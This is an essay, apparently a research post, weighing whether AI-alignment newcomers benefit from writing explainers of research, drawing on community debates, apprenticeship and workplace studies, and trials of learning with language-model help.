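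If everyone did what they were assigned, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. No student club could recruit that many, but MATS turns down enough applicants. It could ask 400 of them to spend a fortnight on a task, randomly assigning half to write an explainer and half to do mini-projects, and give both groups the same amount of feedback. Many would drop out, so MATS would have to count everyone in their original group whether or not they finished. Two years later, someone would need to look for all 400, including those without a staff profile.

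## Do beginners' explainers do harm?

An explainer can help its author and still waste its readers' time. The clearest statement of this objection comes from a LessWrong reader who had sometimes recommended writing explainers, and who reviewed *Call For Distillers* as part of the site's yearly review of older posts. Nominations had closed by 22 December 2023 (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*) and the results came out the following February, so the reviewer was judging more than a year and a half of newcomers' explainers.

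The reviewer wrote that a "Distillation Wave" had followed Wentworth's post, though the field had been ready for one and the post might not have caused it. Some of the results were great, but many were "kinda meh", and the reviewer now felt "a bit of a flinch/ugh reaction" on seeing "distillation" in a title. Explaining research well takes a lot of skill, which most of the people doing it didn't have yet, so good explainers had become harder to pick out. The reviewer still thought it reasonable for people to write explainers as a way to learn.

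*How to get people to produce more great exposition* predicted in May 2022, a month after the Berkeley group announced its contest, that encouragement and prize money would mostly produce mediocre explanations, because hardly anyone knows how to explain things well and it is difficult to learn alone. Bright school students also write terrible mathematical proofs, but they can reliably improve by taking a course or working through a textbook. No such course existed for explanation. Its preferred solution was to study explanation as a science and turn the findings into techniques others could use.

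In a comment, Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He said his call had taken little effort to write, but he didn't think it had addressed the main bottleneck. Another commenter found most distillations, including many of their own, "useful as a learning exercise but completely useless for most other people".

The practicum that began that summer was a small attempt at the scientific approach, in which each participant would test a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful. In *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, the organisers admitted that they were "not sure of it" themselves.

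### Who gains and who pays

The reviewer's two opinions are compatible because the writer gets most of the benefit of an explainer, while much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose skilled writers publish 10 explainers, 9 of them good, and then 40 beginners publish one each, 8 of them good. The number of good explainers nearly doubles, from 9 to 17, but the share that are good falls from 90% to 34%. If a reader needs five minutes to judge whether an explainer is worth finishing, the average time to find a good one rises from less than six minutes to about 15.

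If a good explainer saves its reader ten minutes, searching for one used to be worthwhile but no longer is. A reader who gives up searching misses the skilled writers' work as well as the beginners'. No single beginner causes this, since each adds only one post out of 50. A beginner may also learn a great deal from writing that post.

These numbers are invented, and the real number of explainers was small relative to the rest of LessWrong. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* puts the number of posts published there in 2022 at 5,330. Even if all 48 contest entries had been posted there, they would have been less than 1% of that total. Beginners' explainers can't have crowded out other posts, but they could have made "distillation" a less useful word for someone looking for a good explanation.

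Readers' votes also help separate good explainers from mediocre ones. Of two posts that link to Wentworth's call, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated explainer of a mathematical theory of time and causality, has 174 points, and a distillation of Hubinger's "training stories" written for SERI MATS has 15. Someone who reads only highly rated posts will avoid most of the mediocre ones. But somebody has to read a new post before it has any votes, and a popular explanation may still be wrong.

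The reviewer didn't name or count the disappointing explainers. The problem is worth taking seriously because one experienced reader was weary of them and a commenter had a low opinion of their own work, but these two accounts don't show how common it was.

### Errors, lost nuance, duplication and expert time

Documented errors include the mistake in the explainer that won the Berkeley contest and the wrong numbers in one of Kwa's early examples. Someone caught both errors, and no critic gave an example of an explainer that had led a researcher to a false conclusion.

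A beginner can also repeat an error or omission in the source. One commenter on *Call For Distillers* asked whether a distiller's job should include spotting mistakes, and assumed that distillers would start work only once there was some confidence in the original claims. That confidence is hard to get in alignment theory, where many arguments have no formal proof. Kwa's explainer left out the condition about mixing policies, as Wentworth's post had. Someone who read both might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although the explainer was based on the post.

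Explainers for beginners may lose nuance, but no case has been documented so far. When a translator described a plan for his partner to write easy-to-understand texts about AI safety, another commenter expected the simplification to lose important nuance and suggested having an extra person check it. Such losses are hard to document because few readers of a simple version go on to compare it with the original. But they are easy to cause. For example, Wentworth's result is that someone who makes efficient choices acts *as if* they had assigned probabilities. Cutting "as if" makes the sentence smoother but turns it into a claim about what goes on in that person's head.

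Some explainers covered the same material, though it isn't clear that this did any harm. The ELK report alone inspired at least two, the story about King Croesus and Hobbhahn's long summary. A reader who finds one useless may still like the other. But ten similar summaries would be a waste, especially if each writer had to invent the same diagram.

Oderinwale proposes making the parts of an explanation reusable. A researcher could cite an existing diagram or interactive demonstration and embed it in a new article instead of building another. This would suit beginners, who could improve one example without writing a whole introduction around it.

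The easiest harm to estimate is the expert time that explainers take up. Two judges scored each of the 48 contest entries. At 15 minutes per reading, the 96 readings would have taken 24 hours, in a field that was already short of mentors. Helping a writer takes much longer than scoring an entry. If each entrant had received the two hours that Wentworth gave Kwa, the total would have been 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. Some of the judging time was useful, since the contest identified at least one student who seemed ready for SERI MATS. But the organisers were looking for talented students, and someone who only wants to practise has less reason to ask for the same attention.

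Beginners' explainers may also lead alignment researchers to write less carefully, if they assume that a student will tidy up after them. A commenter who does research in both arithmetic and enumerative geometry raised this concern. Authors in arithmetic geometry are expected to explain themselves, while poor and incomplete explanations are normal in enumerative geometry. The commenter accepted that this sometimes lets people in enumerative geometry move faster, but doubted that it was wise to expect less explanation from researchers. It is not known whether any alignment researchers wrote less carefully for this reason after 2022.

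### Why ask novices?

Olah and Carter thought that a good explanation could take as much understanding as the original discovery. If they were right, beginners seem to be the wrong people to write explainers. The best reply is that experts misjudge what beginners will find hard.

In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) studied how well people predict novices' performance. OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, describes one experiment in which people estimated how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take, with detailed instructions, to learn simple tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. Experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the larger their error.

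Tullis and Feder (2022) treat this as part of a broader bias, in which people's own knowledge distorts their estimates of what others know. They cite studies of it in medicine, law, education, business and politics. Teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimate what their students know. An earlier study that Tullis and Feder cite found that warning people about the bias doesn't reduce it, so an expert who simply resolves to be clearer will probably still leave things out.

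One reader's complaint under *Call For Distillers* shows what this can look like in alignment. Proof writers would state that an object has some property and rely on the reader to remember a second property and a rule connecting the two, often without mentioning either. Once the reader had worked all this out, about 90% of a proof turned out to be obvious, and nothing marked the 10% that made it work. The same reader had given up on a series of posts about infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to learn and act under deep uncertainty. Enough other people seemed to have given up too that someone was offering a job explaining it.

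A newcomer who has just worked through a proof can probably still remember which parts were hard. If people underestimate the difficulty of material more as they gain expertise, someone who learned it last month should underestimate it less than someone who has worked on it for ten years.

But Hinds's experiment doesn't show that novices write better explanations. Its participants estimated times for a task that experts could do well, and someone who knows where people get stuck may not know how to help them. In a comment on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, one reader listed three ways explanations fail: some are popular but misleading, some impress every expert but are too hard for beginners to follow, and some are as dull as a textbook. The research on expertise gives a reason to worry that beginners won't be able to follow experts' explanations, but novices' explanations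 may still mislead them.

The evidence therefore supports a joint effort like Kwa and Wentworth's, in which a beginner finds the obstacles and an expert explains how to get past them. Instead of writing a whole explainer, a careful beginner could list the sentences where they got stuck. A researcher could read the list in five minutes and learn a lot from it.

The case for a full explainer by a beginner rests more on the scarcity of skilled distillers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, grant, argued that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, and that most people with those skills choose research for its status or impact. In July 2021, even Distill, the journal that published Olah and Carter's essay, announced a one-year break and warned that it might last indefinitely. A newcomer's "good-not-great" piece can then be valuable because nobody more skilled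 is going to write one.

This is a good argument for explaining an important post that nobody has made readable. It is much weaker for the ELK report, which already had several explainers, or for anything by a researcher who writes clearly. Contests and reading lists tend to direct beginners to well-known sources, where another mediocre explainer helps least.

### What to publish and what to keep

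Beginners can avoid most of the harm to readers by treating writing and publishing as separate decisions. In the experiments on learning by explaining, students who explained material to themselves did at least as well as those who explained it to an imagined peer. A newcomer can therefore keep a practice piece private and still learn most of what they can from writing it. They can also send it to one mentor, who will see the same evidence of ability as in a public post.

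A writer who keeps everything private gets no public comments and can't be noticed by strangers. Errors that a LessWrong reader would have pointed out may also go uncorrected. These are good reasons to publish some pieces, but a beginner's first few are unlikely to be the best ones to publish.

Labels are an easy way to improve practice pieces that are published online. "Distillation" is a poor label because it covers both a student's exercise and an expert's finished explanation. A more useful note would state how long the writer has studied the subject, whether the original author has read the piece, and which parts are new. Readers could then judge the piece without relying on the writer's opinion of its quality. However, writers hoping to impress employers may not want to call their work an exercise, so the labels would probably be used mainly by the most honest writers.

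grant's safeguard was a check by a senior researcher, which takes much less time than writing the piece. Kwa's case only partly supports this, since his explainer may have saved Wentworth only an hour or two. A writer can lower the cost by sending the author a few specific statements to confirm instead of a whole draft. This would catch many misreadings, though probably not an assumption that the author also takes for granted or a passage that loses newcomers.

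Publishing only what is new would do the most to limit the harm. When LessWrong's moderators featured *Call For Distillers*, they suggested that people could start contributing by improving the site's wiki pages on AI. If ten beginners improve the same page, readers still have only one page to read, and it is a better one. Another commenter thought that many people, rather than one writer, should look for good examples, but noticed that readers usually can't suggest any until the post is published.

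A newcomer can add an example in a comment under the original post. The (1.5,1.5) counterexample to Wentworth's result would fit in a few sentences. People already reading the argument would see it there, and Wentworth could reply directly. If he answered that he had taken mixing for granted, the newcomer and later readers would learn about that condition, and nobody would have spent more than a few minutes on it.

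## Does this route keep juniors on low-status work?

Writing explainers could also hold back the people who write them. Researchers tend to get more credit for discovering something than for explaining it. A junior who becomes known for clear explanations may get more requests for them and have no original work to show when they apply for a research job.

This could happen to a talented junior even if each decision makes sense at the time and nobody thinks they are weaker than their peers. Suppose Ana and Ben, two equally able juniors, join a team that needs one explainer a month. Either of them would take five days to write a first one. Ana volunteers, and with that practice she needs only three days for each one after it. Asking Ana instead of Ben now saves two days each time, so the team always asks her. After a year, Ana has spent 38 days on explainers, while Ben has spent those days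 on research. When a good research question comes up, Ben gets it because he has more research experience.

### A job for people who aren't good enough?

Some advice adds to this risk by treating explaining as something for people who can't do research. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* thought a fairly large group of aspiring alignment researchers "just wouldn't be good enough" to do very effective research, and that many of them might be more effective as distillers. The commenter admitted this might be wrong, and hoped the idea would encourage people who doubted their ability to learn the material well and teach it. Rogers-Smith gives a milder version, advising people to treat distillation as the fallback in mathematical research.

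The suggestion that people write explainers because they couldn't manage research doesn't fit the skills Wentworth asked for, such as finding the central intuition in a mathematical argument. If explaining is as demanding as *Research Debt* suggests, people who can't do research would probably struggle with it too. But the belief can hurt juniors even if it is false. A mentor who holds it may think ten explainers on a resume look worse than two.

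The wider culture of the field may have the same effect. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argued that most AI safety training programmes prepare people for research and that this creates a status feedback loop. If newcomers learn to see research as the goal, they may assume that anyone in another role failed to reach it.

Some people leave before they can get stuck, so a study of those who stayed in the field would miss them. In *Research debt, double distilled*, Lucy Keer (2017) recalled a standard line from after finishing a thesis, "I love physics but I'm bad at research". Keer had wanted to keep going back over the same ground until it made sense, and saw this as a valid route to original research, but academia didn't reward it. Keer wrote that distillers "tend to disappear quickly" in such places.

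### Tailors and butchers

People enter many trades through simple, low-status tasks, and these tasks often lead to more advanced work. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn by doing small but real parts of the work among people who do all of it. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because newcomers have an accepted place in the work, and peripheral because they do only part of it.

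One of their examples is the apprenticeship of Vai and Gola tailors in West Africa, which lasted five years on average. Apprentices learned to make each garment in reverse. They began with finishing work such as attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later to cut the cloth. Handling finished garments taught them how the parts fitted together, and sewing taught them why the tailor had cut the pieces that way. This order also kept beginners from making the most serious mistakes. Throughout, they could watch masters and older apprentices make whole garments.

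Lave and Wenger's counter-example comes from Marshall's 1972 study of supermarket butchers. A new apprentice learned one task, usually running the automatic wrapping machine. If he did it well, the store kept him there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some stores, apprentices at the machine couldn't watch the journeymen (fully trained butchers) cut meat. When a manager told one apprentice to take badly arranged trays back to the journeymen, he was "scared to go in the back room" because everyone there knew so much more than he did.

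The managers did this because their departments made money when skilled butchers repeated short tasks quickly, and teaching took the butchers away from those tasks. Trade school didn't make up for the lost experience, because it taught students to make wholesale cuts that supermarkets didn't use and to sharpen knives, which a company delivered to the stores already sharp.

The tailors' apprentices could see the skilled work and knew what they would learn next. Many of the butchers' apprentices had neither advantage, though wrapping meat is not obviously more menial than hemming cuffs. If they wrapped well, the store also had a reason to keep them wrapping, just as Ana's speed at writing explainers was a reason to keep her writing them.

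These cases show how an apprenticeship can succeed or fail, but not how often either happens. Brown and Duguid (1996) also warned in *Stolen Knowledge* against treating legitimate peripheral participation as another name for apprenticeship, since Lave and Wenger meant it as a way of analysing learning rather than a teaching method. Being able to see the work clearly is also not always enough to learn it. The podcast Talking About Organizations describes the butchers' case as a cautionary tale about how the difference in power between experienced and inexperienced workers can hinder learning. A junior might attend every research meeting and still be too intimidated to ask why the team dropped an idea.

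### What a distiller can see

An independent distiller sees mostly finished work. Brown and Duguid argue that learners have to "steal" much of what they need by observing practitioners, because no teacher can put all of a practice into words. Their example is the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore, who learned nothing from a great musician's lessons but picked up a lot by listening to him play at other times.

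Like the lessons, a published alignment post rarely describes the questions its author dropped or the proofs that failed. Kwa saw a little more, but only because Wentworth answered his questions.

Independent distillers can stop whenever they like, because no manager profits from their staying. They are more like the trade-school student practising wholesale cuts than the apprentice at the wrapping machine. They could spend a year writing explainers that no researcher needs and mistake this for progress towards a research job.

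An adjunct distiller can see much more, and the work may be very demanding. Shortly before Wentworth's call, Abram, in *Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, the theory that many readers had given up on. Abram had worked carefully through the first three posts more than once and still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. Applicants had to be able to fully understand the mathematics, which included topology and functional analysis, and edit well. The work would probably include explaining the theory again from the ground up, helping with a textbook and exercise sheet, and editing or writing up further posts. A reader later asked whether the advert had led to a hire and was told that it had.

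Someone who rebuilds a theory for a textbook is already close to doing research on it, and may well find gaps along the way. But the advert didn't mention what the job might lead to. A researcher with a good adjunct has much the same incentive as the supermarket manager to keep them where they are, because each week the adjunct spends on their own research is a week without help on the write-ups. The adjunct also learns little about doing research if the researcher just emails finished notes and gets back clean prose, however advanced the mathematics is.

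### Who gets asked

There seems to be no data on whether alignment teams keep giving write-ups to the same juniors, but economists have studied a similar problem in other workplaces. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, looked at work that helps an organisation but does little for the worker's own career. They surveyed 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon about how an assistant professor should spend 50 extra hours to improve their chances of promotion. About 90% ranked research papers and conference talks above committee work.

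They then examined what happened when a large public university emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for committee volunteers. Only 3.7% volunteered, and women volunteered at more than twice the rate of men. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5% of the committee members.

To find out why, Babcock and colleagues put students into groups of three for two minutes at a time. Anyone in the group could press a button. If nobody did, each student got $1. If someone did, that student got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Each student earned more if somebody pressed the button, and the most if somebody else did. The students played ten rounds with changing partners. One version had men and women in the same session, and a second had only one sex in each session. In a third version, an additional student looked at photographs of the group and asked one member to press the button.

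| What was measured | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty who volunteered for a committee | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Times a student pressed the button in ten rounds, mixed sessions | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Times a student pressed the button in ten rounds, single-sex sessions | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance that the fourth student asked a given member of a mixed group | 39% | 27% |
| Students who pressed the button when asked | 76% | 51% |

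Women pressed no more often than men in the single-sex sessions, so a greater willingness to help doesn't explain why they pressed more often in mixed ones. A further experiment also found no sign that women were more generous. Babcock and colleagues concluded that people expect women to volunteer and act on that expectation. Men in a mixed group wait for someone else to volunteer, but in an all-male group they can't count on a woman to do it.

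Students also pressed the button much more often when the fourth student had asked them to (65.5% of the time) than when the fourth student had not (14%).

None of these people were alignment researchers writing explainers. An explainer usually has its author's name on it and a future employer can read it, which is rarely true of committee work. The experiments also didn't test whether saying yes once leads to more requests, because the students never learned who had pressed the button.

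Babcock and colleagues suggested that in real workplaces the pattern could reinforce itself. People with less time for research would look less productive, so giving them the non-research work would seem efficient. That is roughly what happened to Ana, but it remains a hypothesis. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people are more likely to ask those they expect to agree, even when everyone could do the task equally well. If alignment teams behave the same way, women may write more than their share of the explainers.

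Babcock and colleagues recommended assigning such tasks in turn or at random rather than asking for volunteers. A research brief on their paper, the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability*, adds that managers could credit the tasks in annual performance reviews. Everyone on an alignment team, including senior members, could take turns writing up a colleague's result. Ben's first explainer would take two days longer than Ana's, but he would get faster with practice too.

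### Do good distillers leave?

The field may also have the opposite problem. In an August 2022 comment on Julian Hazell's post *Another call for EA distillers*, grant thought that most people able to become good distillers become good researchers instead. If grant is right, good explainers aren't trapped, and the field has trouble keeping them in that role. grant also called distillation "a great way to build and demonstrate skill" and suggested fellowships devoted partly or wholly to it.

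Hazell agreed that it would demonstrate skill, but thought the two kinds of ability overlapped only partly. He expected distillers to be better at communicating and simplifying, and researchers to be better at creative work and at going deep into one area. Another commenter, PabloAMC, pointed out that distillers can work remotely more easily, while researchers often need to live near a research group. Someone who can't move might therefore remain a distiller for reasons unrelated to ability.

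grant's argument is also only about people who would make good distillers. It offers little comfort to a junior who writes decent explainers and has never had a chance to try research. Even a very good distiller needs a job to move to, and junior roles in theory were scarce in 2022.

When the best distillers leave for research jobs, the others may even find it harder to follow. Suppose 20 people start out as distillers and half of them would do good research. Within two years, eight of those ten and two of the other ten move into research jobs. Only two of the ten still distilling would do good research, so the share has fallen from 50% to 20%. A mentor who knows this has some reason to be wary of anyone who has written explainers for two years, including those who stayed because they enjoyed it. This is a selection effect, since writing explainers made nobody worse at research. grant could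 be right about the best distillers while others get stuck.

### Staying on purpose

Writing explainers doesn't trap someone who wants to explain research for a living. Wentworth, like Olah and Carter, saw a place for long-term specialists in this work.

Some organisations pay for this kind of work. FAR AI's *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)* sought people to explain the organisation's findings to scientists and others. The skills it listed included technical writing, graphic design, preparing presentations and managing a website and social media. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was hiring for its communications team, it described a week of its writers' work. One writer had helped another team cut a document to 66% of its length while improving it, and another had three short essays ready for LessWrong. MIRI described the team as largely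 self-directed, which is very different from routine work.

These jobs require more than explaining theorems, so a newcomer who wants one should also practise editing other people's work, designing diagrams and writing for several audiences. They should judge the job like any other, by its pay, security, chance of promotion and how much say they would have in what they explain. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* thought an organisation could offer distillers more mentorship, contacts and job security than they would get by applying for grants individually.

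Some jobs combine research with writing explainers. Another commenter said that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was hiring research assistants and fellows whose duties would include some distillation. Someone in such a job can try explaining, and may find they prefer it, without giving up the chance to do research.

### A stepping stone or a trap?

Counting how long people spend as distillers can't show whether they are trapped, because some want to stay. In a better study, researchers would ask juniors at the start what they hoped to be doing in two years. Every few months, they would record how much time the juniors spent on explainers, who had asked for the explainers, and what else the juniors were working on.

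If writing explainers keeps juniors on low-status work, those who wanted to do research would get more requests for explainers after each success and fall behind similar juniors who had spent the time on something else. If it helps them move into research, explainers would take up less of their time over time, and they would get their first research project sooner than those peers.

Comparing the careers of people who have written ten explainers with those of people who have written two would be misleading, because people who can't find research work have more time to write explainers. A team could avoid this problem by assigning write-ups by lot, which is also a fair way to share the work. After a few years, someone could compare the careers of members who drew many write-ups with those of members who drew few, though it would take many teams to learn much.

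In the meantime, a junior who takes on adjunct work can agree with the researcher on a time limit, such as three months or three explainers, before starting. The limit shouldn't depend on finding a replacement, because that condition kept the butchers' apprentices at the machine.

The junior and the researcher should also agree on credit. The junior's name should be on every explainer, and if the researcher uses one of the junior's examples or corrections in a paper, the researcher should acknowledge it there. A reference describing what the junior worked out alone would also help, since strangers can't tell this from the explainer.

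The researcher has to include the junior in discussions of unfinished research. A weekly call about corrections to a draft is useful, but the junior learns more about research from a meeting where the team decides what to try next and what to abandon. The junior needs to be free to ask questions there.

The next task is probably the most important thing to agree on. A junior could have a time limit, full credit and a seat in every meeting, and still get another explainer to write when the three months are up. The next task can be small. After explaining Wentworth's theorem, for example, the junior might spend five days working out how much of it still holds when policies can't be mixed.

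An independent distiller has nobody to make this agreement with, but can still choose a stopping date and a first research problem before starting to write. They can also send the original author one specific question and see whether it leads to a conversation. If the author doesn't reply and the third explainer is no harder to write than the first, the distiller should probably start on the research problem early.

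## What is left of the case when a language model can write the explainer?

Wentworth asked for distillers in 2022 because researchers had too little time to explain their work. Anyone can now paste a difficult alignment post into a language model, get a readable explanation within a minute and ask follow-up questions. The model can also invent examples and look for unstated assumptions. If a reader asked what Wentworth's theorem depends on, a current model would quite likely mention the condition about mixing policies, which Kwa left out even after three days of work.

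### What readers gain from a person

Readers tend to like what models write. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which people from various scientific fields compared research summaries with versions a model had simplified. They preferred the model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements and for simplicity in 70.

That doesn't show that the simpler versions were accurate. Some lost precision because the model had replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with general phrases such as "very difficult". That phrase doesn't convey that a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a whole class of other problems. Someone who needs the simpler version is unlikely to notice the loss, so the researchers then had experts correct the texts.

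Models may also make a finding sound broader than it is. *LLM or Human?* (2026) lists this among the faults that earlier studies found in model-written research summaries, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a cause. Scientists often write sentences like "teaching improves learning" without saying how often or for whom this is true. Two leading models read such sentences more broadly than the scientists may have intended. But laypeople also read them differently from scientists, so a beginner could make the same mistake.

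Defending beginners' explainers on grounds of accuracy would be risky. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives three reasons why many people think models have largely solved summarising. Readers usually prefer model-written summaries to human ones, models acting as judges also rate them higher, and the model-written summaries contain fewer invented claims than the human summaries used for comparison. The second reason is weak, because a model may give higher ratings to its own writing or to whichever text comes first. The third counts against the assumption that people make fewer things up. Stronger models have come out since most of these tests.

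A better defence is that someone has to check the explanation. Suppose 100 people each ask a model about the same post and spend 15 minutes comparing its answer with the original, for a total of 25 hours. If one writer instead spends five hours checking a single explainer and everyone relies on it, the group saves 20 hours. This is Olah and Carter's argument about research debt, applied to checking instead of writing. But readers have little reason to rely on a beginner's check unless the original researcher has also looked at the explainer.

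A beginner can also publish things that nobody has written down. A model could have suggested reasons why Wentworth's set-up needed several decisions, but it couldn't have known which reason he had in mind until Kwa asked him and posted the answer. Kwa's advice to base explainers on conversations with researchers is therefore better now than it was in 2022, but an explainer of a clear, published paper is now hard to justify as a service to readers.

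### Learning with a model's help

Many controlled studies have tested whether people learn more or less with a model's help. The best-known warning comes from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes, a second had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

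*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam, which everyone took without AI. The version with hints removed most of the harm but produced no clear benefit on the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports 17%), an effect size of 0.74. The assisted group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding bugs,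 probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
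| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may reflect who was in each group. Still, the programmers without AI averaged about two-thirds, so most of those who used AI to understand the library did about as well as those without it.

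The experiment most like writing an explainer had a more encouraging result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, that group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. Some of this gap may be due to cheating, since more of the AI group broke the rules on that test. When the students were tested again a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, though chance could more easily explain this smaller gap.

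Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, but about 9% of them, probably around seven people, had it do the work. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the students without AI, but when they wrote another essay without help a week later, they did slightly worse than that group. Seven people are too few to establish much, but Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards using AI to support their own work. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78. They estimated that AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 across 14 other studies, so these trials don't support a general warning against learning with a model.

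A finished text can be misleading about how much its writer learned. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial by Fan and others with 117 university students. Those who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than the others, but they didn't gain significantly more knowledge or become better at applying it.

The Turkish students probably did badly because they were practising a procedure, and they had little left to practise once GPT-4 had solved a problem. The undergraduates were trying to understand a topic, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Hoogerheide and colleagues had also found no clear gain from writing an explanation instead of rereading. A newcomer might therefore lose little by having a model tidy the prose, as long as they spend the saved time on the argument.

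Outside an experiment, though, people who use AI may just stop sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a mathematics platform, links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes review, the students who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Students who used AI but took as long as everyone else scored the same as students who didn't use it.

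None of these experiments involved a research paper, and the main ones used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions, but it could compare only early ones such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. A stronger model is a better tutor but can also do more of the learner's work, so it could help or hurt learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that trials like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

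### Explaining to the model

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to write their own description of a technique and have a model criticise it, which reverses the usual roles. He expected this advice to date quickly. The newcomer gives the model a good review article to check the description against, then revises and asks again until everything is right. Nanda also suggests having the model set exercises and ask questions.

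Models tend to be too kind to the person asking. Nanda suggests pretending to the model that someone else wrote the description and would be offended by anything less than brutal honesty, so that criticizing it pleases the user. A newcomer often can't tell whether the criticism is correct, so Nanda recommends showing one model's answer to another.

The closest experimental support comes from a different skill, communicating with empathy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a trial in which 968 people practised this skill while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In another trial it reviews, with 329 students, AI feedback that specified what to change made the odds of revising about three times as high as feedback that only prompted students to reflect. A newcomer should therefore probably ask the model to point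 out specific mistakes, though revising more doesn't always mean learning more.

With Wentworth's theorem, a newcomer could write out the proof from memory and spend half an hour trying to break it before asking the model for a counterexample. Someone who asks first may understand the counterexample (1.5,1.5) perfectly well, but they miss the practice of searching for one, which is closer to what a researcher does.

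### How selectors respond to polished text

Now that weaker applicants can also submit a well-written explainer, readers can tell very little about an author from the prose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a similar problem among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't hold among those who also appeared on the rosters of two major contests, probably because qualifying for those contests screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. Two people can hand in the same assisted work and have very different skills, and a test without AI can reveal the difference.

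In its guide *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, last updated in July 2025, Anthropic asks applicants to write the first draft of their application themselves and then refine it with Claude, its language model. Applicants may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says they can.

A ban on using AI at home is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to a platwhere they could record participants' screens. The participants were paid online workers, so the rates may differ for job applicants, who have more to gain and more to lose by cheating.

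MATS seems to have had no clear policy on AI-written applications in early 2026. According to the unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, applications that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged as AI-written were implicitly penalized, and the analysis recommended stating the rules openly. Mentors may have disliked the style. Applicants who relied heavily on models may also have been weaker in other ways.

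Contractor and Reyes used Pangram too, and it flagged 6.6% of the text by students who weren't allowed AI. Some of those students may have cheated, but others may write in a style that resembles a model's. Applicants can't do much about being wrongly flagged, except keep their drafts and be ready to discuss them.

LessWrong, where many beginners publish their explainers, now has stricter rules than either employer. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put model-written text in labelled blocks. This includes a person's draft that a model has substantially revised and a model's draft that a person has edited. Light editing by a model, code and help with research don't count. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector, even from established users, and is unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly labelled blocks.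 In *A letter to the editor*, a new member says they looked through the rejected posts and were surprised at how many the moderators had turned down as suspected model output.

The moderators mainly argue that readers take a post as its author's testimony. A reader may ask why the author is so confident about a claim, and an author who didn't write the sentence may reread it and realize they aren't confident. One commenter added that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work" that models greatly weaken, if not destroy.

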